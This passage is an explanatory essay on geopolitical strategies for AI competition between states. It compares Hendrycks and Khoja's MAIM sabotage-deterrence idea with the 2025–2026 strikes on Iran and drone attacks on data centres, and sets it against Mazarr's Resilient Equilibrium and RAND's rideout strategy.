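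Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. One of their targets was Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. The location did not save the plant, but it meant that only the largest American bombs had much chance of reaching it.

The strikes seriously damaged Iran's facilities, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors left the country. They had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and they could no longer say where it was. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026. In this case the attacks left outsiders knowing less, so later decisions depended more on guesswork.

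An AI programme might react to sabotage differently from a nuclear one. A country that lost a data centre could buy new chips if its suppliers would sell them, whereas nobody openly sells enrichment machines to a country suspected of building a bomb. AI researchers could also carry on with smaller computers, and copies of a model are easy to hide. Sabotage would therefore probably delay an AI project for less time than a nuclear one, though a few months may matter far more in AI.

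### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The strikes confirmed that cheap weapons can reach commercial data centres, as Hendrycks and his co-authors had assumed. But they were part of a wider war and were not meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they are weak evidence of whether the threat of such an attack would restrain a developer.

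Governments can now justify hardening data centres more easily, because any owner of a large one in a dangerous region has an ordinary reason to defend it against drones. A rival would find it harder to tell this protection from preparation for a bid for dominance.

### What strategists have proposed since

In early 2026, Mazarr proposed an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely and keep up in AI so that it had less to fear. They would also protect their data centres, power grids and other vital systems well enough to survive an attack and respond to it. Mazarr says MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

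Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, so that no single moment will give one country total power. He reported that most accounts of official Chinese thinking fit this view. Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and did not think a moment of great strategic disadvantage was approaching. Delaney found that influential people in China were more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

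If those accounts are right, the Chinese government has had little reason to adopt MAIM or to fear it. Mazarr conceded that this could change if a single great threshold came into view. In September 2026, China's state security minister warned about American AI, a sign of growing concern, but did not threaten sabotage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China's leaders may prefer to leave American projects alone, let the Americans develop the technology first, spy on their work and then make better use of it.

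Frelinger and Mueller (2026), both RAND researchers, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would remove some of the fear behind racing, though it does not try to win the race or slow it, since a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less need to hurry. A rival that relied on sabotage for its own safety would still see a resilient American industry as a danger.

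The dispute over resilience therefore depends on how likely one side is to gain a decisive advantage. If Mazarr is right that power will shift gradually, protecting data centres is sensible, and a rival has little reason to object. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that AI systems improving AI could produce a sudden leap, the same protection could hide an extremely dangerous project. Fast progress during 2026 has made Mazarr's assumption somewhat less plausible than when he wrote.

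Some measures would help in either case. Delaney recommends research into ways of checking that states keep to an agreement, which would be useful even to governments that never threatened sabotage. Mueller recommends better methods of tracing secret attacks, so that a state does not blame the wrong country for a failure. He also advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, because an insecure rival may believe it. He adds that governments have limited influence over such exaggeration, since AI companies attract investment by making large claims.
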